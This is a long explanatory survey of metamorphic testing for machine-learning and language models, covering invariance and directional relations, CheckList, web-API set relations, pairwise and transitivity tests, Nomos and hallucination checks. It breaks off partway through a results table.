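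- They attach a second group by two cables. This creates a loop between the groups, which can make one of the original cables unnecessary. The researchers kept only cases in which a separate, exact algorithm confirmed that a label had changed.
- They attach nothing, but lower the price of an unused cable until it belongs in the tree and replaces another.

The researchers trained copies of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on random graphs with 16 nodes. Some copies received only ordinary training. Others were also trained, by one of several methods, to keep their answers the same when a second group of nodes was attached to the graph by a single edge.

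| Result for 16 towns with 16 attached | Ordinary training | Invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a label after a one-cable attachment (an error) | 2.91% | 0.52–2.02% |
| Changed the affected label after a two-cable attachment | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Changed an affected label after a price change | 99.5% | 99.5–99.6% |

Accuracy on unedited graphs stayed essentially the same. A tester who measured only accuracy and stability would therefore see an improvement and not notice that the models now often missed attachments that changed the answer. The price test would not reveal this loss either. The share of correctly solved graphs on which a model passed both the one-cable test and the price test rose from 97.0% to as much as 98.9%.

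Dong and Qin's explanation is that no attachment in training changed the answer, so the model could do well by paying less attention to attachments in general. They did not trace how this happens inside the network. The same idea might explain why even a small ε made the MNIST models less responsive to larger changes, but neither study tests this.

The loss can be avoided on this task. The researchers ran an ordinarily trained model separately on each part of the graph that a single cable or a single shared town joins to the rest. It then made no errors on the one-cable attachments and still responded to 98.1% of the two-cable ones. This works because minimum spanning trees can be computed part by part, which few tasks allow. Another possible remedy, which Dong and Qin propose but did not test, is to include answer-changing attachments in the training data.

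The two-cable attachments used unusually cheap connecting cables, so we can't be sure that the attachment itself explains the contrast with the price changes. The comparison is also limited because all the graphs came from one random generator. On larger graphs with 64 towns, the damage from invariance training was easier to see because it also reduced accuracy and the response to price changes.

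### What follows for language models

None of these experiments used a language model, but researchers have long tested language models both for changing their output when they should not and for failing to change it when they should. Dong and Qin cite 2018 work by Niu and Bansal, which tested dialogue models with both edits that should change the response and edits that should not. Niu and Bansal used the term "over-stability" for a model's failure to respond to edits that should change its response. Such a test can show that a model ignores a negation, a changed number or a missing premise. To attribute the fault to robustness training, researchers would also need to compare versions of the same model with and without that training. They would usually have to rely on human judgement or rules of thumb to decide whether an edit changes the correct answer.

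The graph results also suggest which edits to choose. Suppose a developer trains a model to ignore irrelevant sentences added to arithmetic problems, such as a remark about the colour of some apples. Changing a number in the original problem, like changing the price of a cable, would be a weaker test because the model might respond correctly while still ignoring every added sentence. A better test would add "Two of the apples were rotten, so she threw them away", which has the same form as the training edits but changes the answer. The test would then need a directional relation, which states how the output should change, because a test that expected the same answer would count the model's mistake as a pass.

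## How can a test say in what way the output should change?

The change that a directional relation requires depends on the kind of output. It might be a different label, a higher score, a shorter list or a box in a new position. Below, x is the source input, x′ is its follow-up, and y = f(x) and y′ = f(x′) are the model's outputs. The choice of output relation determines which faults a test can find and how much the tester must know about how the edit affects the correct answer.

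### What counts as the same output

Even y′ = y needs a definition before a computer can check it. For a classifier, two outputs usually count as the same if they have the same label, even if their confidence scores differ.

When the output is a number, requiring exact equality is often too strict. *DeepTest* (2017) tests neural networks that steer cars, using road images with altered lighting, weather or blur. It allows the steering angle to vary within the range of the model's errors on the original images, because a road scene rarely has a single correct angle and a car can safely tolerate small differences. A drawback is that a less accurate model gets a wider tolerance.

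For text, testers often compare meaning. *LLMORPH* (2026), a tool for testing language models, uses a small language model to turn each answer into a vector and measures the angle between the vectors. Two answers are equivalent if

sim(y, y′) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ≥ 0.8,

where u and v are the vectors for y and y′. For relations that require different answers, the default threshold is 0.4, so a pair with a similarity of 0.6 is neither equivalent nor different. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reached the same two thresholds by starting from 0.6 and adjusting it on trial data. The thresholds can cause false alarms, and they can also hide faults. "The room was clean" and "The room was not clean" share most of their words, so they may get a high similarity although they contradict each other. For program code, Zheng and colleagues suggest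 functional equivalence, which means that two programs count as the same if they behave the same way.

Agents need yet another definition. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as a flight search. Two runs of the same task may use different tools and end with different messages but still make the same booking. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, therefore compares the state of the system after each run. For travel tasks, a short program called a verifier checks that the reservation is confirmed and has the right passenger's name. Let S₀ be the starting state, and let S and S′ be the final states after the original request and a reworded one. The relation is

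v(S, S₀) = v(S′, S₀),

where v is 1 if the agent met the goal and 0 if it did not. This formula compares two verdicts, so two failures also satisfy it. If the first run books nothing and the second books a seat for the wrong person, both verdicts are 0. Comparing S with S′ directly, apart from details such as booking numbers, would separate these cases.

Gupta's main results are success rates, which makes this a robustness test. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. The runs covered only 20 tasks, and half of them also included simulated tool failures. GPT-4o fell to a similar level, and both models are now old. Gupta's general definition also allows a relation to specify a different final state, such as two reservations when "one ticket" is changed to "two tickets".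 In most of the benchmark's relations, though, the expected result stays the same.

### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought invariance tests and directional tests together in CheckList, a method for testing language models. The tester fills in a grid with a row for each capability, such as vocabulary or negation, and a column for each of three types of test:

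- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known labels. "The food is not poor" should be positive or neutral.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should not matter. Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change its sentiment.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

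Ribeiro and colleagues ran the invariance and directional tests on unlabelled tweets. In November 2019 they tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives some of the failure rates.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negate a negative word ("not poor") | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
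| Negate at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | Minimum functionality | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Change a location | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Add a positive phrase | Directional | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

Google's service rated over a third of the tweets as clearly more positive after Ribeiro and colleagues added an insult. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also don't represent the models' overall performance, because the researchers chose to publish tests with high failure rates.

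The directional tests in the table allow a tolerance of 0.1. Adding praise requires y′ ≥ y − 0.1, and adding an insult requires y′ ≤ y + 0.1. A model that ignores the added sentence passes both tests, so we cannot tell from BERT's 0.0% failure rate for negative phrases whether it understood them. The minimum functionality tests partly solve this problem because they have labels.

Other CheckList tests specify the exact answer expected after the edit. One test for detecting duplicate questions changes "Donald Trump" to "John Green" in one question of a pair, after which the model should answer "not duplicates". This is a stronger requirement, since a model that keeps answering "duplicates" fails. BERT failed 35.1% of tests of this kind, and RoBERTa failed 30.1%.

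Ribeiro and colleagues also held a five-hour session with the team responsible for Microsoft's service. The team came up with about 30 tests, roughly half of them invariance or directional tests, and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate experiment with 18 participants, those with the full set of CheckList tools found an average of 6.2 significant bugs, compared with 2.2 for those working unaided. But the participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the experiment did not measure the value of directional tests.

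### Differences, opposites, orders and bands

The simplest test requires only that the new output differ from the original (y′ ≠ y). If a bridge closes, a navigation app should give a different route to a driver whose usual route crosses it. But any other route passes this test, including one over a second closed bridge.

An opposite relation also specifies the new answer. For numbers, the relation is y′ = −y, as in the *HOMRS* (2021) example sin(x + π) = −sin(x). The answers to the yes-or-no questions "Is Ann older than Ben?" and "Is Ben older than Ann?" should be opposites, unless the two are the same age. Exact opposites are common in mathematics but rare in ordinary language. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues accept either "positive" or "neutral" for "The food is not poor", presumably because food that is not poor isn't necessarily good.

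Order relations specify only the direction of the change, in either a non-strict form (y′ ≥ y) or a strict one (y′ > y). The outputs can also be word labels, provided the labels have an order. *MTGP* (2023) gives the example of a program that labels whole numbers below 1,000 "small", numbers from 2,000 upwards "large", and those in between with an empty label. If the number increases, the label must stay the same or move towards "large". A strict relation would be wrong here, because 1,200 and 1,300 should get the same label. Special cases also easily break strict relations, as zeros did with the rule about sums in *Bug or not Bug?*, and a single zero is enough to break a strict relation about products.

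Tests of self-driving cars often use strict order, which requires an output to increase or decrease. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires a car to slow down when a pedestrian appears in front of it. The paper also uses invariance relations, such as requiring the steering to stay the same when an obstacle's speed changes.

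An order relation can be much weaker than the rule behind it. *AutoMT* (2025) uses a language model to turn traffic rules into relations. In one example, the rule is to stop at a red light before entering a crosswalk or intersection, but the resulting relation is only that the car should slow down when the tester adds a red light. A car that slows from 50 to 45 km/h and drives through the light would satisfy the relation as stated. The tester can strengthen the relation by setting a minimum reduction m, so that y′ ≤ y − m.

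A band sets both a minimum and a maximum, in proportion to the size of the input change:

α‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d(y, y′) ≤ β‖x′ − x‖.

Here d is the distance between the outputs, and α and β are constants chosen by the tester. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) uses such a band for a robot arm whose target object has moved. As a simpler example, suppose a program estimates taxi fares, and each extra kilometre should cost between 1 and 3 euros. If a trip becomes 2 km longer, the fare should change by between 2 and 6 euros. A program that ignores the extra distance would fall below this range, and one that adds too much for it would go above. However, d measures only the size of the change, so a fare that fell by 4 euros would also pass. If the output is a single number, the tester can avoid this by using y′ − y instead of d(y, y′), but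 must still justify both constants.

### Relations between returned sets

Many programs return a set of items instead of a label or a number. In *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, Segura, Parejo and colleagues studied interfaces that let other programs search or update a service such as Spotify. They describe six "metamorphic relation output patterns", which specify how the outputs should be related but not how to change the input. In the table, S is the source output and F is the follow-up output.

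| Pattern | Output relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | F = S, in the same order | Repeat a search, but name the default sort order explicitly |
| Equivalence | F and S have the same items, in any order | Sort videos by date instead of rating |
| Subset | F ⊆ S | Limit a video search to 20 km from New York instead of 50 km |
| Disjoint | F ∩ S = ∅ | Search for an artist's albums from 2014 instead of 2012 |
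| Complete | S = F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃ | Search separately for short, medium and long videos |
| Difference | F \ S = D, where D is known | Upload a shorter video with a new description, so that only the description, length and file size change |

One bug they found was in a Spotify search for albums with the word "redhouse". The service reported 21 matches when it showed 20 results per page and 27 when it showed 50. The page size should not affect the total, and Spotify's developers confirmed the bug. The researchers wrote 60 relations for Spotify and YouTube and ran 4,720 tests. The tests found violations of 21 relations and led to 11 bug reports, 10 of which developers or other users have confirmed.

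Set relations are difficult to check on a live service mainly because its data may change between two searches. A service may also leave items out of a long list to save time, which can break a subset relation even when the filter works correctly. Segura and colleagues therefore repeated each failed test and, with three exceptions, used only searches that returned 1 to 50 items.

Subset relations also miss some faults. If the 20 km filter wrongly hides half the eligible videos, the remaining videos are still a subset of the original results. The complete pattern can detect missing items, because the short, medium and long videos together must include everything in the original search. To catch duplicates, the tester can also check that the sizes of the three lists add up to the size of the original list.

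Segura, Durán and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relation Patterns for Query-Based Systems*, also described how the input changes. For example, adding a condition with AND should give a subset of the original results, while adding an alternative with OR should give a set that contains them. Tu and Lee (2025), in *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems*, start from the outputs. Their program runs a batch of searches, lists the pairs of results that fit a pattern and leaves the tester to work out why. If all the images for "funny cats" also appear under "cats", the tester might infer that the same should hold for other animals and try "funny pandas". The tester's judgement matters because the results come from the system under test, so a pattern in them could be due to a bug.

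Set relations also suit models that find several things in one image. Valle and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for lesions in a medical image. If the tester adds a separate region to the image, the program should still find everything it found before, so y ⊆ y′. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) uses a stricter relation. The tester inserts a new object into a photograph, removes that object from the output, and requires the remaining detections to match the original ones. Unlike the subset relation, this would also catch a detector that reported an extra object that was not there.

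### Outputs that move with the input

For boxes around objects, the natural output relation is equivariance, f(τ(x)) = τ(f(x)), under which the boxes must move with the image.

*Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) applies the idea to object detection by rotating or flipping the correct boxes along with the image. It compares the detector's boxes with these by their overlap:

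IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B).

Suppose two boxes have the same height, each is 40 pixels wide, and one is 10 pixels to the right of the other. They share a strip 30 pixels wide and together cover 50, so the overlap is 30/50 = 0.6. A test that accepts any overlap above 0.5 would miss this 10-pixel error. Rotation causes a further problem because most detectors draw boxes with upright sides, so after a 45-degree turn the correct box is no longer a rotated copy of the old one.

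Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, measured how much a one-pixel shift affects object detectors. They placed each test photograph on a slightly larger black background in four positions, so that no part of it was cut off. They computed average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, using the best position for each photograph and then the worst. RetinaNet's score ranged from 53.9 to 59.0, Faster R-CNN's from 55.7 to 62.1 and CenterNet's from 49.2 to 57.3. Each model's gap was as large as the differences between the models. Blurring the model's internal representation of the image before each reduction in resolution narrowed Faster R-CNN's gap from 6.4 to 4.6 points.

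This measure uses ground truth and records how much the violations can affect accuracy, so it tests the relation only indirectly. A direct comparison of boxes would need a tolerance, because these detectors predict on a coarser grid than the image (eight times coarser for RetinaNet), which makes small errors in position hard to avoid.

### Which relations can a constant model satisfy?

Suppose a sentiment model returns a score from 0.00 (fully negative) to 1.00 (fully positive), and the label is "positive" above 0.50. It gives "The room was clean" a score of 0.80. The table shows five relations applied to this sentence, with invented scores for the follow-ups. Scores have two decimal places, so there are 101 possible scores, and the third column shows how many each relation rules out. The last column is for a model that returns 0.80 for every input.

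| Follow-up | Output relation | Scores ruled out | Model's score | Model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The room was not clean" | Label must differ | 50 | 0.35 | Pass | Fail |
| "The room was tidy" | Label must stay the same | 51 | 0.62 | Pass | Pass |
| "The room was very clean" | Score must not fall | 80 | 0.80 | Pass | Pass |
| "The room was very clean" | Score must rise | 81 | 0.80 | Fail | Fail |
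| "The room was dirty" | Score must be the opposite (0.20, give or take 0.05) | 90 | 0.30 | Fail | Fail |

The relations at the bottom rule out the most scores, but the number of scores ruled out does not alone determine whether a relation catches a constant model. "Must not fall" rules out 80 scores, and a constant model still passes. "Must rise" rules out only one more, the unchanged score of 0.80, so a constant model fails. Requiring exactly equal scores would rule out 100 of the 101 scores, and a constant model would still pass.

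We can check the other relations in the same way. If f(x) = c for every input, then:

- Equality and non-strict order become c = c and c ≥ c, which are always true.
- Difference and strict order become c ≠ c and c > c, which are always false.
- The opposite relation becomes c = −c, which is true only if c = 0. A program that returns 0 for every sine therefore passes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the exception is a constant score of 0.5.
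- A band with α above zero fails whenever the input has changed, because the distance between the outputs is zero.
- A fixed set is always a subset of itself but never a strict subset. Two fixed sets are disjoint only if they are empty.
- A detector that always reports the same box fails when the image shifts. A detector that never reports anything passes, because an empty list has nothing to move.

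Segura and colleagues found examples of this in their work on web interfaces. They planted 317 faults in four programs written by students, and their relations detected 302. In seven of the 15 undetected cases, the faulty program returned either nothing or everything, whatever the search. They point out that any sensible manual test would expose such a program. They found that requiring a strict subset was enough to detect some other faults.

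### What stricter relations require of the tester

The test can require a strict subset only if the tester knows that the filter removes something. If every video in the original search was already within 20 km of New York, the narrower search should return the same list, and a correct program would fail the test. The tester can check this in advance with a small database, but that is much harder with YouTube.

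Both failures in the hotel example leave doubt about whether the model or the expected relation is wrong. "Very clean" is usually stronger praise than "clean", but a reasonable model might give both the same score, and a model that had already given "clean" a score of 1.00 could not score "very clean" any higher. The opposite relation assumes even more. Guests expect a clean room, so a dirty one may be worse than a clean one is good, and nobody can say that the correct score for "dirty" is 0.20 rather than 0.10 or 0.30. The tester can be much surer that "dirty" should not score higher than "clean", but a model that gives every review the same score would satisfy that relation.

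*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) calls defining a metamorphic relation a "one-time effort", after which the relation can be reused for many inputs. This is reasonable for a relation that holds for almost every input, but a stricter one may need a separate check for each kind of sentence. For example, adding "not" reverses the sentiment of "The room was clean" but has little effect on that of "This is an international flight", which Ribeiro and colleagues expect to stay neutral.

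A tester who is unsure how the output should change in each case can instead predict the average change over many cases. For example, adding "very" to 500 sentences should raise their average score for praise, even if the correct score doesn't rise for every sentence. A model that gives every sentence the same score would fail this test.

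## What can be tested by comparing several outputs or reusing the model's own answers?

If a model rates one film review above another, it should still do so after a tester adds the same sentence to both. This check uses four outputs, and the tester doesn't need to know whether the sentence should raise or lower a score, only to expect that it will affect both reviews in much the same way. Other metamorphic relations connect three answers or the results of twenty games, and some use the model's first answer to write the next question. These can reveal contradictions that a single before-and-after pair would miss, but many start from an answer that may itself be wrong.

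### Two reviews and one added sentence

Manino, Rozanova and colleagues call this property pairwise systematicity in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs for two source inputs, and y₁′ and y₂′ the outputs after the same edit to both. The general form is

P_src(y₁, y₂) ⇒ P_flw(y₁′, y₂′).

The premise P_src is a statement about the two source outputs, and P_flw is what must then be true of the two follow-up outputs. For film reviews, with s as the score for positive sentiment, the relation is

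s(y₁) > s(y₂) ⇒ s(y₁′) > s(y₂′).

Suppose a model gives review A a score of 0.80 and review B a score of 0.60. After the tester adds "My friends were happy, though." to both, A gets 0.85 and B gets 0.90. A test that requires a cheerful sentence not to lower the score would pass for both reviews. A pairwise test, which requires the reviews to stay in the same order, fails because B now scores higher than A. The tester can also use the pairwise test with an added sentence about the weather, without knowing whether it should raise or lower the scores.

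Manino and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa trained for sentiment on 10,605 film reviews, using six added sentences.

| Added sentence | Position | Pairs that violated the relation |
|---|---|---|
| "My friends were happy, though." | End | 10.0% |
| "Anyway, the sound of the rain outside was soothing." | End | 9.0% |
| "As always: popcorn and coke make everything better!" | End | 7.8% |
| "Thank you." | Start | 6.8% |
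| "I watched this movie with my brother." | Start | 5.7% |
| "Here is my review:" | Start | 4.5% |

A model that ordered the reviews at random each time would violate the relation for about half the pairs, so the researchers reasonably describe this model as fairly systematic. Sentences at the end reversed more pairs than sentences at the start, but the end sentences were also more cheerful, so we can't tell whether position or content caused the difference.

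Some of these reversals hardly matter. The test counts a swap between two reviews that score 0.998 and 0.997 the same as a swap between 0.9 and 0.1. A tester could avoid this by comparing only reviews whose scores differ by at least a set amount. The added sentence may also reasonably affect two reviews differently, since "My friends were happy, though" makes more sense after a complaint than after praise.

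Manino and colleagues also looked at which reviews were involved in the most violations. The worst was "This isn't a 'Friday' worth waiting for", which the model had classified as positive and which violated the relation in 26.9% of its pairs. Two of the four reviews they list had no violations, one that praised a director and one that called a comedy "wretched". The model had misclassified all four. The researchers conclude that pairwise tests find a different problem from accuracy tests and that testers should use both. The two reviews without violations support this, because they show that the model can be consistently wrong about a review without changing its place in the order. Four reviews are too few to show whether a high violation rate is a sign of misclassification.

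### Millions of pairs from a few thousand reviews

A relation with one source input gives k tests for k reviews, while a pairwise relation gives k(k − 1)/2. The researchers report over 112 million pairs for each added sentence, but this figure (10,605 × 10,604) counts each pair in both orders, so there are about 56 million different pairs. The tester can reuse outputs across pairs, so each new sentence requires only 10,605 more runs of the model.

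However, these tests are not independent. For example, 100 reviews form 4,950 pairs. If an added sentence moves one review from the lowest score to the highest and leaves the other 99 in order, 99 pairs violate the relation, because the moved review now ranks above every other review instead of below. Reporting 99 failures would be misleading, because they all come from the model's treatment of one review.

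A margin of error calculated as if there were 56 million separate observations would therefore be far too small. A tester can get a more realistic one by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole reviews and recalculating the violation rate for each sample. The number of pairs is also a poor measure of how varied the tests are, since a million pairs of similar film reviews may all miss a fault that appears only in restaurant reviews.

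### Comparing a hidden layer with the output

Manino and colleagues adapted the pairwise form to study the internal workings of a language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. "Some roses bloom in spring" implies "Some flowers bloom in spring", because flowers are the more general category. "No" reverses the direction, so "There was no fruit" implies "There was no apple". Linguists call the first type of context upward monotone and the second downward monotone. A model could reach the right verdict by identifying which word is more general and which type of context surrounds it, then combining the two. The researchers call this behaviour compositional.

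To test for it, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers in one of the model's internal layers. The probe scored how strongly the second-to-last layer indicated that the first word was more general than the second, and its accuracy was 98.8%. The relation is

P_hid(z₁, z₂) ⇒ P_out(y₁, y₂),

where z₁ and z₂ are the internal representations of two word pairs in the same context, and y₁ and y₂ are the model's verdicts. In "There was no …", the word pair with the higher probe score should also get the higher score for implication. In an upward context, it should get the lower one.

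The researchers built about 9 million tests from 292 word pairs and 211 contexts. The model failed 40.6% of the tests overall, with failure rates of 31.2% in upward contexts and 51.9% in downward contexts. The researchers consider the overall result barely better than chance and conclude that the model is not compositional.

The weakness in downward contexts agrees with earlier research, but a model could violate the relation in many of the tests without giving a wrong verdict. Some of the word pairs are unrelated, such as "gun" and "woman" or "potatoes" and "animals". A correct model would reject the implication for both pairs and has no particular reason to score one above the other. The method also requires access to the model's internal layers, which companies that sell access to a model usually do not provide.

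### Three answers that should agree

If a rose is a kind of flower and a flower is a kind of plant, a rose is a kind of plant. This property is called transitivity, and testing it takes three outputs:

v(y₁₂) ∧ v(y₂₃) ⇒ v(y₁₃).

Here v(y₁₂) is true if the model predicts that the relation holds between the first and second words, and ∧ means "and". Manino and colleagues tested a multilingual model on two relations, "is a synonym of" and "is a kind of". They drew random sets of three words and kept those for which the model's first two answers were yes. Its third answer was no in 60.6% to 80.9% of these cases, depending on the relation and the language. In English, the rate was 80.9% for "is a synonym of" and 72.3% for "is a kind of".

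Keeping only the sets that meet the rule's premise matters because an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 sets, the model answers yes to both of the first questions for 100 of them, and 70 of these break the rule. The violation rate is 70% among the sets that met the premise, but only 0.7% among all the sets. A model that answered no to every question would never violate the rule, because it would never meet the premise. A sentiment model that gives every review the same score likewise passes the pairwise test, since it never rates one review above another. A tester should therefore report how many tests met the premise alongside the violation rate.

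Wrong answers can also satisfy the premise. Random words are rarely synonyms, so many of the model's yes answers may have been wrong. Suppose the model classifies "chair" and "spoon" as synonyms, and also "spoon" and "cloud". The relation then requires it to classify "chair" and "cloud" as synonyms. The test fails if the model correctly classifies that last pair as non-synonyms, and passes if it gets all three pairs wrong.

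The 80.9% is therefore not an error rate for the third answer, since any of the three could be wrong. The rule is also doubtful for synonyms, because "hard" can mean "firm" or "difficult", but "firm" does not mean "difficult".

These results date from 2022, and the models are small by current standards, but researchers have continued to test logical relations between answers. *Knowledge Graph Driven Inference Testing for Question Answering Software* (2024) describes a method that reports a fault when a program's answers to some questions are inconsistent with what follows from its other answers. The paper presents this as an alternative to metamorphic testing, although a rule about several related answers is a metamorphic relation in the general sense.

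Drowzee, a tool described in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, avoids the problem of false premises by taking its facts from a knowledge base. It derives further facts using rules such as negation, symmetry and transitivity, and checks a language model's reasoning against them. If the knowledge base is right that a rose is a flower and a flower is a plant, a model that outputs that a rose is not a plant has made a mistake. However, the tester again needs a trusted source of correct answers, a requirement that metamorphic testing was meant to remove.

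### A language for relations over many runs

Properties that compare pairs or triples of outputs are special cases of k-safety properties, which can be refuted only by looking at k runs of a system together. "A person with no income should be denied a loan" is a 1-safety property, because one run can refute it. "A person who is denied a loan should still be denied it if their income falls" is a 2-safety property. The robustness condition is also a 2-safety property. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Nomos, a language for writing such properties and testing them automatically.

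A Nomos specification has three main parts. The precondition states what must be true of the inputs. Then comes ordinary Python code that runs the model as many times as necessary. The postcondition states what must be true of the outputs. One example uses COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminals will reoffend, and requires that a person's predicted risk should not fall if they have committed more felonies. The test works as follows:

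1. Pick a person's record at random and read the number of felonies, say 3.
2. Add a random number from 1 to 10, say 5, and make a copy of the record with 8 felonies.
3. Check the precondition that the new number is no more than 20. If it is higher, discard the test and start again.
4. Run the model on both records. It returns 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 2 for high.
5. Check the postcondition that the second result is at least as high as the first.

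A second example concerns a program that lands a simulated spacecraft on the moon. Lowering the ground gives the program more time to land, so it should succeed at least as often. One game at each height would not be a fair test, because the spacecraft's engines behave partly at random. The specification therefore uses ten random seeds, each of which fixes a sequence of random numbers, and plays one game at each height with every seed. It then requires

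wins at the original height ≤ wins with the ground lowered.

Checking this takes 20 games, so Christakis and colleagues call it a 20-safety property. A fall from seven wins to six counts as a violation, the same as a fall from ten to none. A program that crashed every time would pass, because it would have no wins to lose.

The final version of Christakis and colleagues' paper, published in 2023, covers seven datasets and simulated tasks. They ran 5,000 tests for each property and repeated the whole procedure ten times. For each model, they report the average number of different violations across all the properties.

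| Dataset or task | Model | Properties specified | Properties violated | Different violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Neural network | 12 | 7 | 960.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Decision tree | 12 | 6 | 294.8 |
| German Credit (loans) | Neural network | 10 | 6 | 295.2 |
| German Credit (loans) | Decision tree | 10 | 6 | 286.9 |
| MNIST (digits) | Neural network | 1 | 1 | 15.6 |
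| Speech commands | Neural network | 1 | 1 | 14.2 |
| Hotel reviews | Neural network | 4 | 4 | 3,288.0 |
| Lunar lander | Neural network | 2 | 2 | 3,459.0 |
| Walking robot (simulated) | Neural network | 2 | 2 | 443.5 |

Twenty-six of the 32 properties were violated by at least one model. The number of violations depends heavily on which inputs the tester starts from. For the lunar lander, lowering the ground produced an average of 124.5 violations, while raising it produced 3,334.5. Both properties require that the program not win more often when the ground is higher, so the difference must come from the pairs of games that each test compared.

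No model violated the other six properties, but this is weak evidence that the models had learned them. For four of the six, the researchers found that the relevant feature almost never affected the output. For example, a credit model that ignores the size of a borrower's instalments cannot respond to it in the wrong direction.

Nomos deals with one type of empty premise, an input that fails the precondition. The tool discards any such input and draws another, so all 5,000 tests meet the precondition. But conditions that depend on the model's output have to go in the postcondition. For example, the MNIST property requires that if the model reads a blurred digit correctly, it also reads the original correctly. If the model misreads the blurred digit, the tool records a pass, so a model that misread every blurred digit would pass all 5,000 tests.

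The violations were useful for training. Christakis and colleagues trained ten lunar lander programs normally and another ten by often starting them from positions where earlier tests had found violations. They paired the training runs and compared the version with the fewest violations from each. The extra practice reduced violations in eight pairs and made no difference in two. The highest reward also improved in nine of the ten pairs, which suggests that many of the violations reflected real weaknesses. A Nomos specification could in principle also be the starting point for a formal proof.

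### Asking a question based on an earlier answer

With a question-answering program, the tester can use the first answer to write the second question, whereas in the examples above every input can be prepared before running the model. *Testing Your Question Answering Software via Asking Recursively*, by Chen, Jin and Xie, presents QAAskeR, a tool that does this without labelled answers. Suppose a user asks "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and the program answers "Mary Shelley". The tool combines the question and answer into the statement "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" and turns this into a new question, such as "Did Mary Shelley write *Frankenstein*?" If the program now says no, at least one of its answers is wrong.

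Zhu (2022), in a seminar presentation on the paper, describes the method's three relations: from one open question to another, from an open question to a yes-or-no question, and from a yes-or-no question to an open one. A language model writes the new open questions. The tool checks each new question by combining it with its expected answer and comparing the resulting statement with the original. It then compares the meanings of individual words to measure how closely the program's reply matches the expected answer. "The president of Egypt" and "Egyptian president" score 0.87, and anything below 0.6 is a violation.

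Chen, Jin and Xie tested UnifiedQA, a leading research model in 2021. It violated the two relations that switch between question types more often than the one that keeps to open questions, probably because it had learned to associate each training dataset with a particular type of question. Two people checked samples of the violations and judged about 80% to be real, meaning that at least one answer was wrong. The researchers also tried 20 open questions by hand on Google's search engine, and five led to a violation.

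The *Frankenstein* example also shows how a correct program can fail the test. If the new question is "What did Mary Shelley write?", the program may answer "*The Last Man*", another of her novels. Both answers would be right, but the test would report a violation. The yes-or-no question avoids this problem. Either question may miss a program that gives the wrong author and then confirms its own mistake.

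The method also tests only the facts in the original questions and answers. *Testing Question Answering Software with Context-Driven Question Generation* (2025) points out that when a program answers questions about a passage, QAAskeR may leave whole sentences untested. The paper proposes using a language model to write questions that cover more of the text.

Testers can also check whether a model's explanation is consistent with its answers to follow-up questions. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a method that generates yes-or-no questions from a model's answer and explanation. In one example, a Sikh guest at a charity dinner is donating items for an auction and a Jewish guest is handing out flyers. When asked who is giving, the model chooses the Sikh guest because of the donation. One follow-up question is whether handing out flyers is an act of giving, and the expected answer is no. If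 the model answered yes, its explanation would no longer justify choosing only one guest. Because a language model writes both the questions and the expected answers, a mistake in either could make a consistent explanation look inconsistent.

### Asking a model to check altered versions of its answer

Another approach is to change the answer and ask the model whether the new version is true. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a tool called MetaQA. The model first gives a short answer, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan". It then writes several sentences with the same meaning and several that contradict the answer, and judges each one separately as "yes", "no" or "not sure". If the original answer is correct, the model should accept all the rewordings and reject all the contradictions.

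The tool combines the results into a single score:

S = (a₁ + … + a_N + b₁ + … + b_M) / (N + M).

Each a is 0 if the model accepts a rewording and 1 if it rejects it. Each b is 1 if the model accepts a contradiction and 0 if it rejects it. "Not sure" counts as 0.5 in either case. With five rewordings and five contradictions, if the model rejects three of the rewordings and accepts two of the contradictions, the score is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5, which is the default threshold for treating the original answer as a hallucination.

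Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, which repeats a question several times and checks whether the model's answers are consistent. This often misses errors because the model repeats them. One model, for example, kept giving the popular but false answer that people use about 10% of their brains. SelfCheckGPT gave this answer a hallucination score of 0.2. MetaQA gave it 0.75 because the model rejected rewordings of its own answer and accepted the statement that people use more than 10%.

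The full comparison used 1,582 questions and four language models. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, averaged over three sets of questions. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the tool flagged.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
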